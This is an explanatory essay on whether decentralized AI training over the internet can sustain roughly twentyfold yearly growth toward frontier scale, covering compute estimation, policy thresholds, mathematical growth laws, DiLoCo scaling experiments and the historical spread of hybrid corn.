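# Growth rates that depend on scale, and whether decentralized AI training can keep growing as it nears the frontier

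## Decentralized training and the claim of twentyfold growth a year

Decentralized training means training an artificial intelligence model over the public internet, on computers that belong to many independent owners. Most large models are instead trained by a single company in a data center, where tens of thousands of specialized chips, linked by very fast cables, run as one machine for weeks or months. In a decentralized run, participants may be on different continents, use ordinary internet connections, and join or leave during training. Several startups, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, hope to use this approach to build models that no single company controls.

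Decentralized training runs produce models that are small by industry standards, but the scale of the runs has grown very fast. The best-known measurement comes from *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI. It estimates that the computation used in decentralized runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the largest models in the world. If both trends continue, decentralized runs will catch up within a few years, but it is disputed whether they can keep growing that fast.

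### Training compute and how to estimate it

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers feed it batches of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjust the parameters after each batch so that the function predicts the next token a little better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* sets out the usual convention, which counts only the operations that train the final version of a model and excludes failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

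For language models a simple formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, explains the factor of six. To process one token, a computer multiplies once by each parameter and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four more per parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number used.

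INTELLECT-1, a language model that Prime Intellect and its partners trained in October and November 2024, makes a convenient example. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, give its size as 10 billion parameters and its training text as 1 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a fifth of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, GPT-3 comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations by the same formula.

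One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the rated speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. INTELLECT-1 ran for 42 days on at most 112 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at 36 to 41 percent of their rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. This gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, two and a half times the first estimate. Much of the difference arises because the run began with 4 nodes (here, servers with eight chips each) and only gradually reached 14, so the peak number of chips overstates the average. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilization.

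The same documentation gives 90 percent intervals for its estimates. These span a factor of 3 in either direction where the developer reported the details, a factor of 10 where someone had to fill gaps with assumptions, and a factor of about 31 where the key quantities are mostly guesses. GPT-4 is in the last group. INTELLECT-1 is fully documented, but companies at the frontier, meaning the largest training runs in the world at a given date, often publish far less. Most of the uncertainty in comparing the two therefore comes from the frontier estimates.

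### Centralized, multi-site and decentralized training

In centralized training, all the chips are in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example. Multi-site training spreads a run over several data centers controlled by one organization and connected by fast dedicated links, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. The main reason is electricity, since few locations can supply several gigawatts at once. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. It finds that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

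Decentralized training differs from this in who owns the machines and in the bandwidth between them. INTELLECT-1 used machines from thirty independent providers across North America, Europe and Asia, with connections ranging from 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. Each link in the hypothetical ten-gigawatt network would carry 6 petabits per second, more than a million times as much.

Sources use different terms for training across sites. Kryś and colleagues reserve "distributed" for the multi-site case, while Epoch AI calls its ten-gigawatt plan "decentralized". A survey, *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), distinguishes "organizational" from "community-driven" decentralization, with Meta's Llama 3 and INTELLECT-1 as the respective examples. "Distributed training" is the best umbrella term for any run in more than one place. The twentyfold growth rate applies only to decentralized training.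 Counting GPT-4.5 as "decentralized" would wrongly imply that decentralized training, in the sense relevant here, reached the frontier some time ago.

Independent owners may contribute data-center servers rather than home computers. The nodes of INTELLECT-1 were servers with eight H100s each, in up to eight data centers, and Prime Intellect organized the run. Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as having no central coordinating entity, but they acknowledge that no training protocol has fully achieved this.

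Nodes synchronize by exchanging and combining their updates. Between synchronizations, each node trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the text, without communicating with the others. In INTELLECT-1, a node took 100 training steps between synchronizations, which lasted about 38 minutes. It then computed the difference between its starting parameters and its current ones. The nodes averaged these differences and applied the average as a single large update to their common starting point, so that all copies were identical again when the next round began. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the exchange took a median of 103 seconds among nodes in the United States and 469 seconds when the nodes spanned three continents. A conventional run synchronizes after every step, which ordinary internet connections cannot sustain for a model of this size. The methods that allow rarer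 and smaller exchanges produce a somewhat worse model for the same amount of compute.

### Growth factors and orders of magnitude

Percentages are awkward for growth this fast, so researchers use factors. At 20x a year, the largest run is twenty times the size of the largest run a year earlier. These factors multiply, so growth at that rate reaches 400x after two years and 3.2 million x after five.

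Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of a yearly growth factor is the number of orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, gained in a year. It is 1.30 for a factor of 20 and 0.70 for a factor of 5. A quantity that grows twentyfold a year therefore gains on one that grows fivefold by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year, or 1.30 − 0.70 = 0.60 orders of magnitude.

| | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
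|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training compute | 5x | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| Decentralized training compute | 20x | 1.30 | 2.8 months |
| Decentralized relative to frontier | 4x | 0.60 | 6.0 months |

The values in the first row match those in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which gives the frontier's growth in all three forms. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line, and the line for 20x a year is less than twice as steep as the line for 5x. This makes the difference look smaller than it is, since after three years a quantity growing 20x a year has grown 8,000-fold and one growing 5x a year has grown 125-fold.

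### The estimate of December 2025

Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers on decentralized training and found that the scale of such projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20x a year. The largest decentralized pretraining runs, INTELLECT-1 and two others from Pluralis and Nous, used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That was roughly 1,000 times less compute than the largest models used, such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI concluded that if decentralized and frontier training both kept growing at their current rates, decentralized training would match the frontier in five and a half years, around mid-2031.

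The calculation behind such a date is short. Call today's gap G. Each year the frontier grows 5x and decentralized training 20x, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 4, and after t years it is G / 4ᵗ. Parity comes when this equals 1:

t = log G / log 4

A gap of 1,000 would take 3 / 0.602, or about 5.0 years, to close, not 5.5. In 5.5 years, a gap of 4^5.5, or about 2,000, would close.

Rounding probably explains the mismatch. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 800 times the top of the decentralized range and about 8,000 times INTELLECT-1. Closing those gaps at 4x a year would take 4.9 and 6.5 years, and five and a half years falls between the two. The gap is also smaller between active systems than between finished runs, since the largest active decentralized network Epoch AI found had about 1/300 of the throughput of a frontier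 data center.

The growth rates are more doubtful than the gap. A 600,000-fold increase is 20x a year only if it took about 4.4 years. Over five full years, it is about 14x a year, and closing a thousandfold gap would then take just over six and a half years. The frontier's growth rate is better established, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x a year. Across that interval, closing a thousandfold gap would take 4.3 to 5.7 years if decentralized training grew 20x a year.

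An error in the growth rate changes the projected date of parity far more than an error in the starting gap. If the gap is 2,000x instead of 1,000x, parity arrives half a year later. If decentralized training grows 10x a year instead of 20x, it gains on the frontier by only a factor of 2 each year, and closing a thousandfold gap takes ten years. At 5x a year, the gap never closes. The extrapolation therefore depends almost entirely on decentralized training sustaining a rate observed only while its runs were small.

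Thousandfold growth would not close a thousandfold gap, because the frontier is also growing. It grows about 3,000-fold in the five years of the simple calculation, so decentralized runs would have to grow about three-million-fold in that time to catch up. Epoch AI gave the figure of five and a half years as a conditional estimate, not a prediction. It judged that frontier-scale training over the internet was likely feasible as engineering, but thought decentralized developers were unlikely to gather the necessary compute this decade. It did see room for the current pace to last another 3 to 6 years.

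### Why the gap matters for policy

A week later, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reported both the 20x and the 1,000x figures in *Import AI 439*. He doubted that decentralized runs would ever use more compute than centralized ones, but he thought the trend important and called decentralized training "a political technology". By his count, about five companies can now afford to train a competitive frontier model, while universities, governments and independent groups would have to find a way to pool their machines. Clark has continued to cover the subject, including a distributed training run for a 72-billion-parameter model in *ImportAI 449*.

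Regulators have a more practical interest in decentralized training. Frontier training has so far needed enormous sites, which are hard to hide. Kryś and colleagues call centralized compute an attractive lever for governance because it is easy to detect and few actors control it. A government that knows where the chips are can ask what their owners are training, restrict the export of more chips and, in an emergency, order a shutdown.

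Some rules also depend on training compute. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above a higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, pose systemic risk, and their developers have further duties. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the guidelines, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. By the same formula, 6 × N × D, its training took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is slightly more than INTELLECT-1's and still below the lower threshold.

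The top of Epoch AI's decentralized range, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, already exceeds the lower threshold. The higher threshold is 17 times that amount. Decentralized training would reach it in about 11 months if it grew 20x a year, or 21 months if it grew at the frontier's rate of 5x a year.

A threshold has little effect if the authorities cannot tell who has crossed it. Kryś and colleagues worry particularly about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller workloads at several cloud providers so that no single workload looks large enough to report. The methods that decentralized training depends on make this easier, because they let the parts of a run communicate less often.

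Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of compute, told the publication Transformer that such fears are overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents their view that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough compute for a frontier model, even across several locations, and that a government can track the chip purchases of a dozen companies. This is a strong argument about multi-site training, where one company owns all the sites. It is weaker against a network of thousands of owners, none of whom buys enough chips to attract notice, because it then depends on the premise that such a network cannot assemble frontier amounts of compute. In the same article, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, says that training a frontier model across ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is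 too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI's analysis of December 2025 is more optimistic about the engineering but reaches a similar practical conclusion based on the supply of machines.

The right policy therefore depends on how far decentralized models lag behind the frontier. If they stay a thousandfold behind, rules that reach only large data centers still cover everything near the frontier. Kryś and colleagues accept that government intervention may be unnecessary if the lag remains significant and defensive technology keeps up. If the lag is tenfold, a network with no obvious owner to regulate could produce a model close to the best.

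The discussion so far has treated 20x a year as a constant rate, but there is some reason to doubt that it is. Dividing the compute of the largest decentralized runs of 2025 by 600,000 gives a starting point between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than an hour's work for a single H100. INTELLECT-1 used 14 servers at its peak. On the same hardware and over the same number of weeks, a run twenty times as large would need 280 servers, the next twentyfold step 5,600, and the one after that 112,000. Those 112,000 servers would contain nearly 900,000 H100s, about three times the capacity of the largest data centers at the end of 2025. Faster chips and longer runs would reduce these numbers but not change the pattern. A startup with good contacts can find a few hundred servers, but nobody has yet assembled a hundred thousand from independent owners for a single training run. It is therefore unclear whether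 twentyfold growth is a property of the technology or of its small size.

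## What it means for a growth rate to depend on scale

Whether twentyfold growth can survive as decentralized runs get larger depends on how a growth rate changes with the size of the thing that grows. Let x be the size of a system at time t, for instance the training compute of the largest decentralized run. Its growth rate g is the increase per unit of time divided by the current size:

g = (1/x) × dx/dt

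The growth rate of x is the slope of its natural logarithm over time. A system with a constant rate g multiplies its size by e^g every year, so twentyfold yearly growth is a rate of ln 20, or about 3.0, and the frontier's fivefold growth is a rate of ln 5, or about 1.6. Halving the rate takes the square root of the yearly factor, so a system growing 20x a year would slow to about 4.5x rather than 10x.

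Growth is level-dependent when the growth rate g depends on the system's current scale x. The rate may instead depend on the date, or on how far the system lags behind a larger one. These possibilities are very hard to tell apart on a chart of a single growing system.

### Six growth laws

Under the simplest law, g = r, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. A network growing this way would take as long to go from 10 servers to 200 as from 10,000 to 200,000.

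Many departures from this law involve a ceiling K, the largest size the system can reach with the resources open to it. The logistic law is the most familiar:

g = r × (1 − x/K)

It describes a system that draws on a fixed stock, such as the servers whose owners would ever agree to join. The growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the stock already in use. A network that has signed up a tenth of those servers grows at 90 percent of its initial rate r, and one that has signed up nine tenths grows at 10 percent of it. The system's headroom is K/x, the factor by which it can still grow.

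Gompertz growth also has a ceiling, but the slowdown begins at once:

g = k × ln(K/x)

Every tenfold increase in size lowers the growth rate by the same amount, 2.3k, however far away the ceiling is. This suits a system that meets a new kind of obstacle at each order of magnitude. A training network would behave this way if ten servers needed only goodwill, a thousand needed contracts, and a hundred thousand needed a finance department. The law has a long history in cancer research. Laird's *Dynamics of Tumour Growth* reported that the growth of most tumors slows smoothly for as long as they are observed, and that a Gompertz curve fits it well. Biologists had expected tumors to grow exponentially until they exhausted the host. Laird noted that other functions might fit equally well, provided that their doubling times also lengthened faster and faster.

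Growth can decay without any ceiling at all:

g = a × x^(−b)

Each tenfold increase in scale now multiplies the growth rate by 10^(−b). *Analysing the Structural Identifiability and Observability of Mechanistic Models of Tumour Growth* (González Vázquez and Villaverde, 2025) gives an equivalent law for tumors that grow only at their surface. As a ball of cells gets bigger, a smaller share of it lies on the surface, so b is 1/3 and the volume grows roughly as the cube of time. If a network's staff can connect only a fixed number of servers each month, b is 1 and the network grows linearly. These systems never stop growing, but any competitor that grows exponentially will eventually overtake them, even if its growth rate is low.

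If the exponent has the opposite sign, growth speeds up:

g = a × x^b

This is hyperbolic growth. It would apply if a large network attracted new owners and funding at a faster proportional rate than a small one, perhaps because its models were better. The formula gives an infinite size after 1/(b × g) years, where g is the present rate, so no real system can follow it for long. Hyperbolic growth also has little support in the record of AI as a whole. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI fitted a hyperbolic curve to the training compute of models that ranked among the ten largest by that measure when they came out. In about 1,000 random resamplings of the data, the hyperbolic curve never did better than a plain exponential.

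The last law has a moving target, a frontier of size F that itself grows at a rate g_F:

g = g_F + k × ln(F/x)

This is catch-up growth. The follower grows faster than the leader because it can copy what the leader has already worked out, and this advantage shrinks as less remains to copy. The logarithm of the gap falls by the same proportion each year, so narrowing the gap from 1,000x to about 32x takes as long as narrowing it from 32x to about 5.6x. The follower never fully closes the gap, and its growth rate approaches the frontier's. If the frontier stands still, the formula reduces to the Gompertz law with F as the ceiling. In decentralized training, catch-up is plausible for methods, since developers can read what the leading companies publish, but less plausible for machines, which each network has to find for itself.

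### How little early growth reveals about a ceiling

These laws differ greatly in how soon a slowdown becomes visible. The table compares three systems that all grow 20x a year when they are at a thousandth of a reference size K. K is the ceiling for the first two. The third has no ceiling, so K is only a marker of its size. Each entry is the instantaneous growth rate, written as a yearly factor.

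| Size | Logistic | Gompertz | Decay without a ceiling (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K/1,000 | 20x | 20x | 20x |
| K/100 | 19.5x | 7.4x | 10.8x |
| K/10 | 14.9x | 2.7x | 6.6x |
| K/2 | 4.5x | 1.4x | 5.0x |

At 1 percent of its ceiling, the logistic system has lost only 1 percent of its initial rate r, far too little to detect in a few dozen training runs with uncertain compute estimates. The Gompertz system has lost a third of its rate by the same point, because ln 100 is two thirds of ln 1,000. A long stretch of steady growth is therefore evidence against Gompertz growth toward a nearby ceiling, but not against a logistic ceiling, even one the system will hit within two years.

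Growth that averaged 20x a year over several years was not necessarily steady. Suppose that decentralized training had followed a Gompertz curve through its 600,000-fold rise and could still grow a thousandfold before reaching its ceiling. Its growth rate would have started at about 130x a year and would by now have fallen to about 5x. Constant growth would give the same average, so we could distinguish the two only by looking at the training runs between the first and the last.

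Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why S-shaped curves, which start out nearly exponential and then flatten, are poor forecasting tools. They write growth as a constant rate multiplied by a damping term, which is 1 when the system is very small and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Early data are collected while the damping term is close to 1, so they contain a lot of information about the initial rate and almost none about the ceiling. In one of their examples, the damping term stays at exactly 1 until the system reaches half its ceiling, and then declines. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before the halfway point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

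Mixed populations can have a similar effect. Sandberg and colleagues simulate two epidemics in populations where a tenth of the people differ from the rest in immunity and incubation time. The case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply, because the early cases come mostly from the small group. The first contributors to a decentralized network are probably also unusual. Companies that lend a server to a prominent experiment may be much easier to recruit than the owners a network would need later. If so, the early growth rate is weak evidence of the later one.

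Noise makes the ceiling even harder to estimate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fits logistic curves to synthetic data and finds an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop partway up the curve. The estimates also tend to be too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current size, and they recommend treating them as lower bounds unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early. An S-curve fitted to the compute of decentralized runs would therefore probably show a slowdown just ahead even if none was coming.

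Knowing that every exponential ends is little help in forecasting decentralized training, because it doesn't tell us when growth will slow or at what level. Decentralized training could pass the frontier before its growth levels off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is technically true, since every process meets physical or practical limits, but objects to its use as a talking point against forecasts of AI progress.

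Better evidence about a ceiling comes from outside the growth curve. A training network cannot use more chips than their owners will lend, just as an epidemic cannot infect more people than exist. Epoch AI sees room for today's decentralized networks to grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on comparisons with other large computing networks. If growth is Gompertz, the next tenfold increase would reduce the growth rate by 29 percent with 3,000-fold headroom and by 68 percent with 30-fold headroom.

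### Size, time and distance to the frontier

If the growth of decentralized training slowed, a skeptic would say that it had become too large to keep up its early pace. Someone else might say that investors had lost interest, which is an effect of time, or that decentralized training had come so close to the frontier that little remained to copy.

The Gompertz law shows how completely these explanations can overlap. González Vázquez and Villaverde list it in two versions. In the version above, the rate depends on size. In the other it depends only on time, starting at some value s and decaying at a constant proportional rate k:

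g = s × e^(−kt)

A system that starts at size x₀ and grows at this rate has the following size at time t:

x(t) = x₀ × exp[(s/k) × (1 − e^(−kt))]

As t increases, x approaches a limit of K = x₀ × e^(s/k). Dividing K by x(t) and taking the logarithm gives ln(K/x) = (s/k) × e^(−kt). Multiplying both sides by k turns the right-hand side into s × e^(−kt), which is the growth rate, so:

g = k × ln(K/x)

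Suppose a system starts out growing 20x a year, and its growth rate falls 35 percent every year for reasons unrelated to its size. It follows the same growth curve as a Gompertz system that began at a thousandth of its ceiling, even though a Gompertz system's growth rate does depend on its size. No statistical method can tell the two apart from that one curve, however precise the measurements.

The gap to the frontier is a third variable that makes the problem harder. If decentralized compute grows steadily at 20x a year and the frontier at 5x, then the logarithm of each is a straight line in time, and the date determines both sizes and the gap between them. A regression of the growth rate on date, size and gap could not separate their effects, because all three move together.

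The same ambiguity affects a well-known result about language models. Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest language models grew more slowly after about mid-2020, and it suggests this was because they had caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds. The curve it fitted bends at a particular date, but its explanation is about the models' position relative to the frontier. Evidence for that explanation has to come from what was happening in the field at the time.

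Separating the explanations requires systems whose size, date and gap to the frontier do not move together. Suppose one decentralized network started in 2023 and has since slowed, and another starts in 2027 from the same small size. If size determines growth, the new network should grow as fast as the old one did at first. If time determines it, the new network should grow as slowly as the old one does now. If distance to the frontier determines it, the new network should grow faster than the old one did at the same size, because the frontier has moved further ahead since 2023.

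In a sequel to her first paper, Laird argued that the growth rates of different tumors should be compared only when each has reached the same fraction of its own ceiling. Some of her tumors slowed strongly while the host was alive, while others grew almost exponentially throughout the observation period. She took this as further evidence that the slowdown is a property of tumor growth, not the result of a dying host failing to feed the tumor. Her method is hard to apply to decentralized AI training networks because it requires calculating each ceiling from a fitted curve, and the networks are only a few years old. They also share methods and compete for the same machines, so they are not independent experiments.

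Sudden shocks can also help show whether growth depends on size or time. Suppose the Gompertz system in the table had reached a tenth of its ceiling, where it grows 2.7x a year, and then lost nine tenths of its servers. Its growth rate should jump to 7.4x a year if it depends on size, but stay at 2.7x if it depends on time. A real test would be harder to interpret, since owners who left may rejoin more readily than new owners join, which would look like an effect of size.

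Any forecast depends on why growth slows. One large investment could reverse a slowdown caused by lost enthusiasm, but if the cause is size, the same investment would produce less growth at each stage. In pure catch-up growth, the rate never falls below the frontier's, so decentralized training would keep closing in on the frontier, but more slowly.

### Lower growth and decaying growth

Decentralized training wastes some compute. Whether this makes growth decay depends on how the waste changes with size. The relevant quantity is effective compute, the amount of centralized training compute that would have produced an equally good model.

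Suppose first that a network always wastes 30 percent of its compute. Effective compute is then 0.7 times actual compute, and it grows at exactly the same rate. Next suppose that the waste increases with the number of nodes n:

E = n^0.8

Taking logarithms gives ln E = 0.8 × ln n, so effective compute grows at 0.8 times the growth rate of the number of nodes. If the number of nodes rises 20x a year, effective compute rises 20^0.8, or 11x, a year. This rate is lower but just as constant, and still more than twice the frontier's yearly factor. For the growth rate to decline, the exponent has to fall as the network gets larger. The penalty applies only to growth that comes from adding nodes. If faster chips or longer runs supply half of the 20x growth in logarithmic terms, effective compute grows about 15x a year.

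The exponent of 0.8 comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that going from 1 node to 8 is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in nodes carried the same penalty, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and it rests on experiments with at most eight nodes.

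Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) reported those experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tested DiLoCo, the synchronization method behind INTELLECT-1, by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas (each node's copy of the model). They tuned the settings for each combination and compared the results with conventional training by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text. Making up for even a 1 percent higher loss takes about 23 percent more compute, according to the power law they fitted to conventional training and assuming that training text grows in proportion to model size.

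Their results suggest that the penalty steepens. In the 2.4-billion-parameter model, going from 1 replica to 2 raised the loss by 0.006, from 2 to 4 by 0.009, and from 4 to 8 by 0.019. In six of the seven model sizes, each doubling raised the loss by more than the one before. The exponent of 0.8 amounts to a simple power law, under which every doubling would raise the loss by the same percentage. Charles and colleagues found that this form predicted the held-out results for their largest tuned model less accurately than a formula with the number of replicas in the exponent. Under the more accurate formula, each doubling of the replicas raises the logarithm of the excess loss (the loss above a fixed minimum) by about twice as much as the previous doubling. They leave open which form is right.

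Two later experiments go beyond eight replicas. *LACCO* (2026) reports DiLoCo's loss for a 134-million-parameter model as 2.941 with 2 replicas, 2.961 with 4, 3.029 with 8 and 3.143 with 16. The increase per doubling grows quickly, though perhaps partly because the experiment kept most settings fixed as it added replicas. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) goes up to 128 workers, each with its own replica. On a 178-million-parameter model, all the low-communication methods it tested got worse with more workers. Even the best, a new method called IsoLoCo, ended with a loss 9.7 percent above that of conventional training. Making up for that would take about seven times the compute by the conversion above, which is rough because it comes from a different set of models. The rule of n^0.8 implies a factor of only 2.6 for 128 nodes.

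The mechanism gives some reason to expect this. In these comparisons, more replicas share the same total amount of text, so each one trains on less of it at every step. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) traces the loss of quality to the optimizer, the rule that turns a replica's errors into changes to its parameters. Each replica estimates the quantities its optimizer relies on from its own small sample, and the optimizer rescales the changes nonlinearly before the nodes average them, so averaging does not undo the distortion.

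But the penalty is smaller for larger models. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9 percent above conventional training in the 35-million-parameter model of Charles and colleagues and only 1.1 percent above it in their 2.4-billion-parameter model. Networks that grow also train larger models, so the added replicas raise the penalty while the larger model lowers it. Moving from 2 replicas and 35 million parameters to 8 replicas and 2.4 billion raises the penalty only from 0.7 to 1.1 percent. In that comparison, however, the number of replicas rises fourfold while the model grows about 70-fold. If a decentralized run got most of its growth from additional nodes, its model would grow much less relative to the number of replicas, and nobody has published a tuned experiment that shows what happens then with thousands of replicas.

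### The argument for decay, premise by premise

The case against continued twentyfold growth can now take a definite form:

1. The fast rate comes from runs that were very small.
2. The inputs behind it cannot keep rising as fast.
3. Each further tenfold increase in scale costs more than ten times as much.
4. New methods will not offset the rising cost.

Therefore, growth will decay before decentralized training reaches the frontier.

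The small base is documented, but it proves little by itself. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of frontier models grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, which compounds to more than a ten-billionfold increase. It found that growth slowed around 2018 but has still been about 4x a year since then. Anyone who had dismissed the early rate in 2012 because the models were tiny would have been badly wrong. Some other technologies also kept growing at their early rates, while others slowed. A small base matters only if something that was plentiful at the start becomes scarce later, which is the subject of the second premise.

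Training compute is the product of the number of nodes, the speed of each node and the running time, so the growth rates of these inputs add up. Running time is the clearest case of an input that cannot keep rising. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that there are economic reasons to expect runs longer than about nine months to be suboptimal. INTELLECT-1 took 42 days. A nine-month run would be 6.5 times as long, an increase that compute growing at 20x a year would match in less than eight months. When one input stops rising, the growth rate drops once and then stays at the new level. If frontier runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, frontier compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x. The growth rate keeps falling only if the inputs stop rising one after another, or if nodes, the most important input, become steadily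 scarcer.

The main objection to this premise is that the ceiling also rises, because manufacturers keep making chips. If a logistic system starts out growing 20x a year and its ceiling doubles every year, its growth slows until it reaches 77 percent of the ceiling, and from then on it doubles every year too. If the supply of independently owned chips grew as fast as the frontier, decentralized training would eventually stop gaining on the frontier but would not fall further behind.

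The third premise does not by itself imply that growth slows. If effective compute is n^0.8, a tenfold increase in effective compute requires about 18 times as many nodes. That is more than proportional, as the premise requires, yet effective compute still grows at a constant rate if the number of nodes does. The argument needs the stronger claim that each tenfold increase requires multiplying the number of nodes by a larger factor than the previous one did. The experiments with small models support this claim, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that a newer version of the method, with eight replicas, matched conventional training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. At that number of replicas, the penalty may disappear in large models.

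This objection is limited because the penalty depends on the number of replicas, and a replica can run on a single server or a whole data center. A project can avoid most of the penalty by using a few very large nodes, but it then depends on a few very large owners. A network of thousands of small owners can't avoid the penalty this way unless groups of them can jointly run one replica over slow connections.

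The record of the methods is evidence against the fourth premise. IsoLoCo did better than DiLoCo at every number of workers tested. Epoch AI calculates that compressing the updates further than INTELLECT-1 did, using existing techniques, would in theory allow runs with about 64 times as much compute over the same connections. But at 20x a year, growth would use up that gain in 17 months. The growth since 2020 already includes the benefits of DiLoCo and the other inventions of those years. To keep growth constant, researchers therefore have to keep inventing methods at a similar pace, and faster if each tenfold increase becomes harder than the last.

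Even if all four premises hold, they imply only that the growth rate falls. Whether decentralized runs reach the frontier first depends on how fast it falls. Decentralized training currently gains on the frontier by a factor of 4 a year. If the logarithm of that factor fell linearly to zero over ten years, decentralized training would just close a thousandfold gap. If it fell to zero over five years, the gap would still be about thirtyfold when it stopped narrowing.

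## Technologies whose growth slowed with scale, and some whose growth did not

Decentralized training is too new for its record to show whether its growth rate falls with size. Several older technologies have longer records, and for some of them researchers measured the inputs to growth as well as the growth itself. None of them works like a training network, but they show what kinds of shortage slow growth and how abruptly.

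### Hybrid corn and a stock that ran out

In the 1930s American farmers began replacing older corn varieties with hybrid corn, which grows from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to its spread in each state and crop-reporting district. He summarized each curve by when the spread began, how fast it went and the ceiling it approached. The study made hybrid corn the standard example of S-shaped growth in economics.

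Iowa farmers planted hybrid seed on 0.7 percent of their corn acreage in 1933, about 10 percent in 1936 and 99.5 percent in 1943, according to Sutch (2008), *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*. The hybrid share therefore grew about 2.4x a year over the first three years and 1.4x a year over the next seven.

The logistic law explains this slowdown. It implies that the ratio of converted to unconverted acres grows at a constant rate. In Iowa that ratio grew about 2.5x a year before 1936 and 2.9x a year afterward. Hybrid acreage grew more slowly only because there was less and less other corn left to replace.

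The share of a state's corn planted with hybrids could not exceed 100 percent, but the level at which it would stop growing was harder to predict. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) found that by 1959 the share was close to 100 percent in most of the Corn Belt but only 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where hybrid seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. He expected these ceilings to shift if breeders improved the hybrids or the market for corn changed. Chip owners may likewise find it worthwhile to lend a training network far fewer chips than they own.

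Iowa was also unrepresentative of the rest of the country. Seed companies entered the most profitable markets first, and breeders had to develop new hybrids for each climate and growing season. Some districts in Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10 percent adoption until after 1948, and farmers in the late regions generally switched more slowly once they had started. The national share did not reach 96 percent until 1960. The first contributors to a decentralized network may be just as unrepresentative of later ones.

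The cause of the early growth is in dispute. Griliches attributed the differences between regions to profit, with farmers switching fastest where hybrids added the most bushels per acre and per farm. Sutch examined field trials in Iowa and agrees that hybrids yielded more, but argues that in 1936 they still had no clear economic advantage. He attributes the first wave of adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company. He attributes the next wave to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one experimental hybrid survived unusually well. If he is right, the droughts caused much of the steep part of the curve. A logistic curve is consistent with either explanation, and also with farmers simply copying their neighbors.

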